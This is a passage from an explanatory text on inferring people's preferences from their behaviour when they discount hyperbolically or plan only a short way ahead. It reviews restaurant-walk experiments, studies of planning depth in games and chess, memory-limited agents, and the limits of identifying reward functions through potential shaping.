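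| Discounting (k) | Delayed rewards for the cafe that produce the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 6.7 to 8.0 |
| 1 | 8.1 to 11.7 |
| 2 | 9.2 to 15.6 |

The observer therefore can't determine either quantity from the walk alone. But if the value of k were known, the observer could narrow down the reward considerably.

In the second example, the noodle shop is closed and the walker may not know it. The long way round goes past the shop, so she may have set out for noodles, found it closed and continued to the cafe. This explanation requires both a strong belief that the shop is open and a high reward for noodles. If the walker thinks the shop is closed, her taste for noodles doesn't affect her route, so the observer learns nothing about that taste.

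### Two donuts and one salad

The third example uses three lunches by the same person. She eats at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, and on the cafe day she takes the long way round. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, meaning that the cafe gives her more undiscounted reward.

An observer who looked only at where she ate would conclude the opposite. Suppose this observer thinks that the two preferences are equally likely at first, and that people choose the restaurant they prefer with probability p. Two donuts and one salad then have probability p² × (1 − p) if she prefers donuts and p × (1 − p)² if she prefers the cafe. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives a posterior probability of exactly p that she prefers donuts. If p is 0.75, the odds are three to one that she prefers donuts.

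Her detour on the cafe day changes the conclusion because it suggests that she was avoiding the donuts, which makes the days on which she eats them weaker evidence of what she prefers. Evans and colleagues also ran a model without time inconsistency. It inferred a preference for donuts and treated the detour as noise, so its predictions of her future choices were very uncertain.

A probability of 0.59 is odds of only about 1.4 to 1, so the three lunches leave the observer close to undecided, even though two of them were donuts. Evans and colleagues report that the probability rises when they use a prior that makes high noise less likely. They give it a 95 per cent interval of ±0.05 without explaining where the uncertainty comes from. The interval can't reflect sampling error, because exact enumeration on a grid has none.

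### How people explained the walks

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In their first experiment, 120 people in two groups judged one walk each. They knew that the walker was well informed and had seen her go to the cafe twice before. They then scored four explanations of the walk from 1 to 3. The researchers had chosen the explanations that people in a pilot study gave most often when describing the walks in their own words.

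People rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second. The other explanations were that the walker wanted variety or was simply following a preference, such as one for donuts or long walks.

This shows that people find temptation a good explanation when someone offers it to them and they already know what the walker likes. The model's observer usually has a harder task, because it must also infer the preference. The second experiment came closer to that task, because participants saw no earlier episodes and had no assurance that the walker was well informed. For the donut walk, the two branches could now differ in quality, and for the detour, the noodle shop was closed. Thirty-one people explained the donut walk in their own words, and 40 explained the detour.

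The researchers sorted the explanations into four categories and translated each into a property of the agent:

| Explanation | Property in the model |
|---|---|
| She doesn't know that the nearer donut branch is open | She gives this a probability below 0.15 |
| She wrongly thinks that the noodle shop is open | She gives this a probability above 0.85 |
| She likes the farther donut branch better | Its reward is higher than the nearer branch's |
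| She gives in to temptation or avoids it | She is naive or sophisticated |

Few explanations fell outside these categories. For each property, Evans and colleagues calculated the *marginal likelihood* of the observed walk, which is its average probability across all agents with that property. They then scaled the four results to add up to one and compared them with how often people gave each explanation.

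The three highest-scoring properties were the same for people and the model on both walks. Both also gave false beliefs and plain preferences higher scores than time inconsistency. The model does so because a sophisticated agent takes the detour only if its rewards fall in a narrow range. With the numbers used above and k = 1, that range is 8.1 to 11.7. An observer who thought every value from 0 to 20 equally likely would expect less than a fifth of sophisticated agents to take the detour. A walker who thinks the noodle shop is open only needs a noodle reward above some minimum. The average for sophisticated agents is low because it includes those who would have gone somewhere else.

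The change between the experiments is good evidence that people use background information sensibly. Temptation came first when people knew what the walker liked and knew, and lower when other explanations were available. The agreement with the model is weaker evidence. With four properties, agreeing on which three came highest is the same as agreeing on which came last, and that would happen by chance one time in four for each walk and one time in 16 for both.

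The comparison also leaves out how common each property is, because a marginal likelihood doesn't include the property's prior probability. The participants presumably did take this into account. If they mentioned false beliefs partly because many passers-by don't know that a shop has closed, their answers could match the model's results without coming from the same kind of inference.

### What 54 per cent can show

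In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and said whether the walker preferred the cafe or donuts. Fifty-four per cent chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 per cent and conclude that most people, like the model, inferred a preference for the cafe.

They give a 95 per cent interval of ±7 percentage points, which runs from 47 to 61 and so includes an even split. The real interval is probably wider. If each person answered once, 27 of the 50 chose the cafe, and the standard error is

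√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.07.

The standard error is therefore seven points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 40 to 68 per cent. Fifty coin tosses would often produce the same result. The researchers would have needed about 600 participants to distinguish 54 per cent from an even split.

The two percentages also measure different things, since the model's 59 per cent is one observer's degree of confidence and the 54 per cent is a share of participants. If every participant had reasoned exactly like the model and then named the more probable preference, all 50 would have named the cafe. The two numbers should match only if people choose each answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it.

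The experiment does count against the simple theory that people take whatever someone chooses most often to be what she values most. Evans and colleagues say they found little support for it. If everyone had reasoned that way, nearly all would have answered donuts. Even if people had answered in proportion to how often she chose each place, only a third would have said the cafe. The actual share was 54 per cent, about three standard errors higher.

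But this doesn't show that the detour changed people's minds. They might have found the question confusing, or thought that people generally prefer healthier food. A second group could have settled this by seeing the same three lunches, but with the direct route to the cafe instead of the detour. If the detour matters, fewer people in that group should infer a preference for the cafe. The paper reports no such comparison. The Future of Life Institute, which helped to fund the research, describes the people's and the model's overall inferences as similar. The data are compatible with that, but also with people guessing.

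### A promise to a friend

The restaurant problems involve temptation over a few minutes. Evans and colleagues applied the same method to procrastination in a companion workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). In their example, a friend has written a paper that is due in eight days, and you can promise to comment on it. The work is tedious and lowers your utility by 1. Once you have done it, you receive a reward R every day until the deadline, because earlier comments help more. Each day that the promise goes unfulfilled lowers your utility by a tiny amount.

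Someone who plans consistently and makes no slips either does the work without delay or never promises. If she works on the day after promising, she receives R on six days, so the work is worth doing if R is above about 1/6. A naive hyperbolic discounter can make the promise and then never keep it. With k = 1 and R = 0.5, for example, six days of reward would total 3, and the work has a utility of −1. On the first day, promising now and working tomorrow is worth about 0.11, so she promises. The next day, working immediately instead of a day later would lose 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 and gain one more day of reward, worth only 0.5/2 = 0.25. She therefore puts it off, and she does the same every day after that because the comparison doesn't change.

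The observer sees someone promise at once and then do nothing for the remaining seven days. An observer who assumes optimal planning infers that she cares little about helping (a low R) and that her choices are very noisy. The noise is needed to explain the promise, because a consistent planner would make it only if she were going to keep it. An observer who also considers naive discounters infers a higher R, though still a fairly low one, because steep discounting accounts for some of the inaction.

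In another example from the workshop paper, John climbs the taller of two peaks despite a small chance of disaster. If he planned exactly, he must value the peak enough to outweigh the risk. The wider model allows for people who imagine only a limited number of outcomes. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent and John imagines ten climbs, he has a 90 per cent chance of imagining no disaster. His choice is then weaker evidence of how much he values the peak.

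### Finishing at the last minute

The book returns to procrastination, this time with someone who eventually finishes. She has ten steps to do a task that costs 1 and brings a single reward afterwards. The reward shrinks by 0.1 for each step she waits. She waits eight times and then does the work at the last opportunity. Two observers update their beliefs after each step. One assumes optimal planning with softmax noise, and the other also gives some probability to naive hyperbolic discounting. Both consider eight possible rewards from 0.5 to 8, of which only 0.5 is less than the cost of the work.

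Just before her last chance to do the work, the first observer gives a probability of 0.005 that she will do it, and the second about 0.2. An optimal planner who wanted the reward would have started at once. She might have waited by mistake, but even a very careless agent has only about an even chance of waiting at each step, so it would wait eight times in a row about once in 250 attempts. The first observer therefore infers that the task is almost certainly not worth doing for her.

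The second observer can also explain the delay by naive hyperbolic discounting. A naive agent with k = 2 and a reward of 4 values working at once at −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 and working one step later at −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so it waits, and it keeps waiting until it has only one opportunity left. The reward is down to 3.2 by then, but working is still worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, so the agent works. The second observer's probability stops at 0.2 because the person being observed may instead be an optimal planner who doesn't care about the reward, or may discount so steeply that she won't work even at the end.

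When she does finish, the first observer has to revise almost everything, and conclude that the reward is much larger than the cost and that her choices are extremely noisy, since she missed a good option so often. The second observer also raises the estimate of the reward but hardly changes the estimate of the noise. The first would then expect her to start her next assignment at some random time, while the second would expect another last-minute finish.

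The comparison is a little unfair to the optimal model, in which the work is equally burdensome every day. A student who plans optimally may leave an essay until Thursday because she has exams until Wednesday. An observer who allowed the burden to vary from day to day would not need to infer extreme noise or a bias. The book also has no data on how often people who wait this long finish in time, so it relies on the reader's sense that nobody should confidently rule out a last-minute finish.

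### Chocolate every time

The workshop paper and the book also infer the preferences of people who may have short planning horizons. The conference slides reproduce two plots from the workshop paper in which an observer infers how good a restaurant is from how often someone chooses it. The observer allows for reward-myopic people in one plot and update-myopic people in the other.

The book applies this kind of inference to the agent that chooses between chocolate and an unknown option with a 0.3 chance of champagne, worth 20. The observer knows these two figures, sees the agent take the chocolate on its first choice, and has to infer how much the agent likes chocolate.

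If the agent plans optimally and has N choices, it passes up the unknown option only if chocolate is worth at least 6N/(0.3N + 0.7). This threshold rises with N because more choices give the agent more chances to enjoy the champagne. An observer who assumes optimal planning therefore infers a stronger liking for chocolate when N is larger, even though the behaviour is the same.

The second observer's prior allows for an agent that plans as if it had only one, two, three, four, six or ten choices left, and the probability that it plans for just one is 0.4. The table uses the book's prior for the value of chocolate, which has a mean of about 10, and an agent that makes no slips.

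| Choices available (N) | Lowest value of chocolate for an optimal agent | Inferred value, assuming optimal planning | Inferred value, allowing for a short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| 9 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 15.0 |

The second observer's estimate hardly changes, because a short horizon becomes a better explanation as the benefits of exploring grow. With nine choices, the probability that the agent considers only the next choice rises slightly, from 0.40 to about 0.54. The observer has learned more about the chocolate than about the horizon. The same pattern appears in the book, where the inferred horizon falls slightly as the number of choices increases.

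The observer also needs to know what the agent expects from the unknown option. The book notes that she may not try it because she is short-sighted or because she doubts it is any good. The example rules out the second explanation by assuming that the observer knows her beliefs. Someone watching a real diner order the same dish every week would have to infer them too.

The book suggests, as an exercise, replacing the short horizon with hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter would also undervalue the champagne it might enjoy later, so it too could choose the chocolate without especially liking it. An observer who sees only one safe choice of chocolate can hardly tell the two explanations apart.

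### Human judgement as the standard

All these examples rely on human judgement, from participants in the restaurant experiments and from readers in the book, to decide which inference is better. This is a reasonable place to start, since a method whose conclusions nobody found plausible would be hard to trust. It is also the right test for cognitive scientists, who study inverse planning as part of human psychology.

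Agreement with human judges is not enough to show that the model can infer what someone really wants. The walker in the experiments is fictional, and Evans and colleagues chose walks that their naive and sophisticated agents would take, so there is no real preference to check the model's or the participants' inferences against. The two sets of inferences can agree because both rest on a correct account of how people behave or because both rest on the same mistaken one.

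The donut walk shows how an observer and the participants could make the same mistake. Gabaix and Laibson's patient agents, who forecast distant rewards poorly, would also set out for the cafe and stop for a donut on the way. If real walkers were like that, an observer who attributed the stop to weakness of will would be wrong, and so would every participant who agreed. People may not be especially good judges of such cases either. If they neglect their own future choices, as Chakraborty and Kendall found, they may neglect strangers' future choices too.

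Evans and colleagues recognise the problem and name alternatives to human judgement as one of two priorities for further work, alongside more realistic applications. One alternative is to set the characteristics of simulated agents and check whether the method recovers them. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) did this for memory instead of discounting. Their simulated agents forget things while finding their way around, and their method accurately recovered how much each agent could remember from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour.

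A simulation has a right answer, which the restaurant experiments lack, but its agents follow the researcher's assumptions. It can therefore show only that the inference works if people are like the model. To test whether they are, researchers would need to observe real people and then change their circumstances. They could do this with the restaurant map by blocking the long way round. Someone who had been taking it to avoid temptation should then end up at the nearer donut branch, unless she likes the cafe enough to resist. Someone who had been taking it because she enjoys the walk would have no reason to give up on the cafe, and would go there by the direct way.

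## Experiments that infer how far ahead an agent plans

Researchers have tested models of planning depth on real decisions, mostly by watching people play games. Games remove most of the ambiguity found in Bob's lunch choices, because the observer knows what the players want. If a player overlooks a winning move, the observer needn't consider whether she wanted to win. Outside games, the observer usually has to infer the goal as well as the planning depth, and researchers have tried this mainly with simulated agents.

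### Errors that depend on how hard the problem is

Jacob and colleagues start from a case that softmax noise can't explain. An agent in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the path to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. Each star has the same value in both mazes, so under the softmax rule no reward function can make the agent likely to choose orange in one and blue in the other. An agent that searches only a little way ahead would make both choices.

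In their *latent inference budget model*, the amount of computation is a hidden variable b, which can change from one decision to the next. The probability of an action is an average over the possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ_b P(b) × P(a | s, R, b)

The last factor is the probability that an agent with reward function R chooses action a after planning with budget b. The method searches for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that best explain the observed actions, which gives a single best estimate rather than a posterior. To reduce computation, Jacob and colleagues use *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and still give a usable answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth, so one run covers all 20 budgets.

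In the first test, five simulated agents moved through a maze with five exits of different value. Their budgets let them search 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead. At the limit of its search, each agent roughly estimated the value of its position from the exits' rewards and distances, ignoring walls. The method was given neither the rewards nor the budgets, but it recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It also predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves in new states, compared with 20 per cent for a softmax model with inferred noise.

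Guessing among the four directions would be right about 25 per cent of the time, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. The more revealing result is that the method inferred the budgets better than the rewards. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors entirely to errors in the inferred rewards, although the agents' softmax noise must explain some of them. The observer also knew the agents' search procedure and their rough formula, which nobody knows for a person.

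### Planning in short bursts

An agent that gives no value to anything beyond its planning horizon has no reason to go anywhere in a large maze until a reward comes within that horizon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models agents that roughly estimate their distance from the goal. Each agent examines a limited number of positions, favouring those that seem to lie on a short route, judged by the steps needed to reach the position plus the estimated distance remaining. It then follows a partial plan to a promising position and searches again from there.

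The size of each search is random. In the main experiments, the agent has a 5 per cent chance of losing patience after each position and stops the second time this happens. On average, it examines 38 positions. The researchers set these parameters in advance. Their observer infers which of 3 to 20 possible goals the agent has and what partial plan it may be following, but doesn't estimate how persistent a particular agent is.

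In one problem, an agent wants a blue gem behind more than one locked door. It uses its first key to get closer to the gem, without realising that it should have collected two other keys, and gets stuck. The observer still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent that plans with a short search could easily make this mistake.

The observer infers the agent's goal and plan with a particle filter, in which each particle pairs a possible goal with a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or departs from it, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every goal before the agent moves.

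Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge an agent's goal at intervals during ten walks, six of which were inefficient or unsuccessful. The people's average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the planning model's and at 0.51 with those of an observer model that assumed softmax noise. The difference is clearest when an agent turns back to fetch a key it had passed. People's judgements and the planning model's both shift to the blue gem as the goal. The softmax observer still rates the yellow gem as more likely, because it treats the steps back as random errors.

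The pilot had only eight people, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their observer on routes and block-stacking moves produced by five people whose goals were known, a check that the restaurant experiments did not allow. Three quarters of the way through, the goal that the observer rated most probable was correct in 79 per cent of the gem problems, which had three possible goals, and in 73 per cent of the block problems, which had five.

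### What can pass for deeper search

Estimating planning depth is harder than allowing for it, because a player who finds better moves hasn't necessarily looked further ahead. For example, in a game won by the first player to get four pieces in a row, a player who has three adjacent pieces with an empty square at each end will win, because the opponent can block only one end. A novice can discover this by imagining the next two moves. A player who has learned the pattern recognises it at once, so she can evaluate the position just as well without searching as deeply.

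*Pruning*, which means dropping unpromising moves from the search, has a similar effect. Suppose two players can each examine about 120 positions. The first considers ten moves at every turn and gets two moves ahead (10 + 100 = 110), while the second considers only the best three and gets four moves ahead (3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120). The second player looks further ahead without examining many more positions, but she will miss a win that begins with a move she has dropped.

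Noise can also hide differences in planning depth. Suppose 60 per cent of a set of puzzles need one move of foresight and 40 per cent need three. A careless player who looks three moves ahead solves 80 per cent of each kind. A careful player who looks one move ahead solves all of the one-move puzzles and, by guessing, half of the three-move puzzles. Both solve 80 per cent overall. To tell them apart, the observer has to sort the puzzles by the foresight they need, as *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* does. In that experiment, people traced a path on their phones that had to collect every gem on a grid without visiting any point twice. In some problems going to the nearest gem each time was enough, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead.

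### Four in a row

The most thorough study of human planning depth uses the four-in-a-row game on a board of 4 by 9 squares. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, assume that players want to win, so they don't have to infer the goal. They do infer how each player evaluates positions, along with how much she searches and how often she overlooks something. Their model chooses a move as follows:

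1. It leaves out some of the patterns on the board at random, to represent lapses of attention.
2. It scores the position after each possible move by adding up weights for patterns such as three in a row, with some random noise.
3. It prunes moves that score too far below the best one.
4. It follows the best line of play found so far for both players, expands the position at the end of that line, and updates the earlier scores.
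5. It repeats the last two steps until it stops, which it does with a fixed probability after each round, and then plays the highest-scoring move.

Planning depth is the length of the best line when the search stops, counting both players' moves. It is not one of the model's ten parameters, but depends on the pruning, the weights and the number of rounds. The researchers also had to fix the size of the noise, because multiplying the noise, the weights and the pruning threshold by the same number does not change the choices. Similarly, doubling all of Bob's rewards and halving α leaves his choices unchanged.

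Forty people played one another with no time limit. The model was fitted to part of each person's games and predicted 40.8 per cent of the remaining moves, on a board with up to 36 empty squares. van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternatives, including versions without pruning, without lapses of attention or without search beyond the next move. They concluded that pattern-based evaluation, search and lapses are all essential for predicting people's choices.

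Held-out prediction shows that a component is useful, but two sets of parameters may predict choices almost equally well and imply different planning depths. Researchers usually check for this with *parameter recovery*, which fits the model to simulated players whose parameters are known. van Opheusden and colleagues report that planning depth can be reliably inferred from choices and isn't confused with the weights of the patterns in their model. They acknowledge that people may use patterns outside the model, and that nobody can rule this out completely. A player who learned such a pattern might appear to search more deeply.

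### Practice and time pressure

In another experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns, but their evaluation of positions did not improve. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard rating for games. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Players also moved faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time does not explain the deeper planning.

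Planning depth also increased among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. These users began with a poorer sense of which positions were good, and that sense improved along with their depth. The model can therefore detect better evaluation, which makes it less likely that the gain in depth in the laboratory was really a gain in evaluation.

A third experiment varied the time limit, which should affect how much people search but not what they want. Thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth increased with the time limit, by about half a move from the shortest to the longest, as expected if the measure tracks search. But people didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper.

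It is odd that people would be less attentive when they have more time. We would expect this result if the fitting procedure sometimes offset a greater estimated search depth with a higher estimated lapse rate, since deeper search improves play and lapses worsen it. This doubt applies less to the learning experiment, where depth rose while lapses fell.

Better pattern recognition may also partly explain why depth increases. In a memory test, experienced players were better than novices at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that these players can evaluate more positions per second and so search further in the same time. Psychologists have long argued over whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead, and Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, discuss the experiments as a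 contribution to that debate.

### How many moves is it really?

The model fits people best when it plans four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. The estimate is high partly because noise accumulates along each line of play, which makes the model's plans for later moves vague. The model also stops searching at random times, often long after its choice is settled. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell, but an observer can't determine from choices alone how strict this rule should be. Depth increased with expertise whichever version they used, so the experiments give better evidence about differences in depth than about how many moves ahead people plan.

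*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* treats this model as a description of experts. The model looks about five moves ahead when it runs 636 rounds of search, the average estimated from the earlier players. The paper compares it with a simpler "Intuitive Gamer" model of people who are new to a game. The two models differ in how they evaluate positions as well as in how deeply they search, so if one fits better, the difference in depth may not be the reason.

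Jacob and colleagues' study of chess has a similar weakness. They assumed that everyone wants to win, trained one neural network on about 6 million human moves to evaluate positions, and then estimated how many positions different groups of players examine. The estimate was higher for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games. But the model used the same evaluation for every group, so if strong players judge positions better, it can represent this only as more search.

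The prediction results are only weak evidence of search, because the models performed similarly. The model with inferred budgets predicted 44.17 per cent of moves, compared with 43.77 per cent for a model that varied how players explore possible moves instead of how many positions they examine, and 42.06 per cent for a model with no search. The increase in inferred budgets in slower games is better evidence, because extra time lets people calculate more, although different people may choose to play slow games.

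### Evidence from time and eye movements

Researchers can test a planning model against response times and eye movements because they don't have to use those data to fit it. van Opheusden and colleagues took parameters estimated from moves alone, added the early-stopping rule, and used the size of the resulting search to predict how long each person would think. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.35 with actual response times. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares visited in the model's search had a correlation of 0.54 with the squares people looked at. Some of this agreement came from lines of play up to seven moves deep.

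These correlations are moderate, and a person may look at a square because it is important without imagining a sequence of moves. But the correlations are hard to explain if players choose by pattern alone. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* infers planning depth from gaze instead of actions. The researchers tracked where people looked before moving through a map with several goals. For each trial, they compared the gaze with the shortest paths through one, two, three or four goals, and took the number of goals on the closest-matching path as the planning depth.

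Thinking time also suggests that people don't have a fixed horizon. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* links the time players spend on a move to how much they would gain from more thought. A person who looks two moves ahead in a simple position may look six ahead in a difficult one, so a single n estimated from all her moves is an average over different amounts of effort. The latent inference budget model allows for this by giving each group a distribution of budgets.

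### Several experts with one reward function

When the goal is unknown, an observer can learn more by watching several agents that share it. Yao and colleagues developed a method that infers a shared reward function and each expert's exponential discount factor, and tested it on simulated experts.

The number of experts strongly affected whether the observer could identify their discount factors. In one small problem, experts choose between a larger reward and a better chance of getting something. The researchers gave the observer each expert's exact choice probabilities in every state and tried discount factors in steps of 0.01. With two experts, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward function that reproduced both experts' behaviour, and about 40 per cent of those reward functions worked badly in new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted, both in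 this problem and in two others. Each additional expert gives the observer one equation for every action in every state, but adds only one unknown per state.

This result depends on the observer knowing the experts' choice probabilities exactly. When the experts never made slips and the observer knew only their best actions, the method estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These were in the right order but didn't match the true values, so the observer could rank the experts by patience but not measure how patient each one was.

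The inference depends heavily on the assumption that agents share a reward function. Suppose one intensive care team takes patients off ventilators early because it worries more about complications than the others do. An observer who assumes that all teams have the same goals would have to attribute the difference to impatience.

### Forgetting instead of short-sightedness

Zhu and colleagues infer a limit on an agent's memory, which can make its behaviour look like poor planning. Their simulated agent starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T contains the reward, so the agent should look at it, remember it and go to the matching arm. At every step, the agent forgets each sighting of the object with probability θ (here a single number, not the full description of an agent). With θ = 0.4, the agent still remembers a single sighting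 after three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 0.22.

The agent chooses well given its poor memory. When θ = 0, it looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. When θ = 0.4, it stays to look several times, and when θ = 0.7, it often forgets on the way and goes back. When θ = 1, looking is useless, so it picks an arm at random.

The observer knows the maze, the reward and how forgetting works, but has to infer θ. It must also keep track of what the agent remembers at each moment, since the same action can be sensible for an agent that has forgotten the object and foolish for one that hasn't. Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter* for this. The outer particles are candidate values of θ, and each has its own set of inner particles, which are possible contents of the agent's memory. After each action, the computer

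1. updates every possible memory by simulating one step of forgetting at the rate given by its θ;
2. works out what an agent with that memory would believe about the object;
3. calculates how probable the observed action was for an agent with that belief and that θ;
4. multiplies the weight of the memory by this probability, and the weight of θ by the average over its memories.

The two levels suit the problem because θ stays fixed while the memory keeps changing. The computer needs to solve the agent's planning problem only once for each candidate θ, before observation begins.

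The error in the estimate, averaged over 11 values of θ from 0 to 1, fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. That is close to ideal, but the true value was always one of the 11 candidates, which made the task easier. Some values were hard to distinguish at first. In a run with a true θ of 0.4, the estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 before settling on 0.4.

The agent with limit θ looks as far ahead as it needs to but plans from faulty beliefs, so θ is not a planning horizon. An agent with a short horizon could still behave like the one with θ = 1, skipping the room because it doesn't foresee any benefit from looking. The difference matters to a helper because a reminder is useless to an agent that immediately forgets it, while the short-sighted agent might need only an explanation of why to look. In a further simulation, Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that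 learned to give moderately forgetful agents more reminders and to tell the most forgetful ones directly what to do.

### Discounting and foresight in the same person

No study reported here infers both hyperbolic discounting and a planning horizon from the same human data. Each leaves out at least one of the two or relies on simulated agents.

| Study | What the agent wants | Discounting | Limit on planning | Whose behaviour |
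|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Inferred | Hyperbolic, inferred | None | A fictional walker |
| Jacob and colleagues, maze | Inferred | None | Search depth, inferred | Simulated agents |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Known | None | Positions examined, inferred | People |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | Known | None | Search depth, inferred | People |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Inferred from a list | None | Search size, set in advance | Simulated agents and five people |
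| Yao and colleagues | Inferred | Exponential, inferred | None | Simulated experts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Known | Not inferred | Memory, inferred | Simulated agents |

Experiments designed to measure either planning depth or discounting tend to remove the other. A board game lasts a few minutes, so a player has little reason to care whether she wins in three moves or in five. Experiments on discounting state the amounts and dates of the payments, so people don't have to look ahead to find them. In the gym problem, each further step adds both a delay and something to foresee, so the observer can't vary them separately.

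An experiment could separate steep discounting from a short planning horizon by varying the waiting time and the number of moves independently. It might offer people a choice between a small sum immediately and a larger one. In some trials, a single obvious move would secure the larger sum, but the payment would arrive a month later. In others, people would have to find a sequence of six moves to get the larger sum, but the payment would arrive immediately. Steep discounters would give up the larger sum when it was delayed by a month, and people with short horizons would miss it when it took six moves to find. With enough choices of both kinds from each person, and several delays and sequence lengths, an observer could estimate the discount rate k and the planning horizon n from the same data.

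## Which reward functions stay indistinguishable when the discounting is known

Even if that experiment succeeds and the observer learns an agent's discount function, its softmax parameter α, and whether it is naive or sophisticated, infinitely many reward functions still fit the agent's behaviour. This is true even if the observer has watched for long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. Some of these reward functions have different implications for what would be best for the agent.

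### One free number for each state

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B or dislike A. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the costs it minimises. If an agent never makes mistakes, its behaviour reveals very little about its reward. A reward of zero for everything makes every action optimal, so it fits anything the agent does.

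Noise helps the observer because a softmax agent's odds of choosing one action over another depend on how much more it values the first. In the gym problem with α = 1, an agent that buys the membership with probability 0.731 must value buying at ln(0.731/0.269) = 1 more than going home. But the odds depend only on differences in value, so raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount leaves the agent's choice probabilities unchanged.

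With n states and k actions in each, the observer has nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves one free number per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that this count is exactly right under exponential discounting. The observer can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π:

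R(s, a) = (1/α) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

If v is zero everywhere, an action's reward depends only on how often the agent chooses it, as if the agent cared only about immediate reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that many IRL methods in effect set v to zero, and so tacitly assume a myopic agent.

*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, turns one of these reward functions into another. The observer picks a number Φ(s), the *potential*, for each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent therefore gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) on its next move. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted by γ and the two amounts cancel. Only the −Φ(s) for the agent's current state remains, and this is the same whichever action it takes.

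*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a softmax policy under exponential discounting determines the rewards up to potential shaping. If an action can lead to several states, the policy also leaves undetermined how the action's reward depends on the state it leads to, because only the average reward affects the policy.

### Shaping without exponential weights

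The loans no longer cancel when discounting isn't exponential. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), an agent is indifferent to receiving 1 now and repaying 2 on its next move, since the repayment has weight 1/2. But one step earlier, the same loan is worth 1/2 − 2/3, or about −0.17, so an agent that foresees the loan will try to avoid it.

Skalse and Abate therefore define shaping by its effect. Two reward functions differ by *naive potential shaping* if, in every state, the naive agent's action values under one equal those under the other minus a constant:

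Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

The constant may vary between states but must be the same for every action in a state. *Sophisticated potential shaping* is defined the same way, but with the sophisticated agent's values. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any potential, a reward function with the required values exists (Theorem 5). They also prove that two reward functions give the same sophisticated or naive softmax policy exactly when they differ by the corresponding kind of shaping (Theorems 6 and 7). These results apply to *episodic* problems, which always end within a fixed number of steps.

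Skalse and Abate construct the new rewards by backward induction. In the last states, an action's value is just its reward, so they subtract Φ(s) from that reward. One step earlier, the value of what follows each action is already fixed, so they can choose the action's reward to give the required total. They repeat this until they reach the start.

No general formula replaces this procedure, because under non-exponential discounting the new rewards depend on the whole route ahead. Under exponential discounting, a single number for the next state summarises everything that follows, so changing a state's potential affects only the rewards for moves into and out of it. Under other discount functions, the agent values the same future differently from each distance, and a change near the end can alter the rewards needed several steps earlier and the plan a naive agent expects to follow.

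### The person who likes buying memberships

The original rewards in the gym problem are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. A hypothetical membership lover gets +1 from buying, −1 from exercising and nothing from the benefits or from going home.

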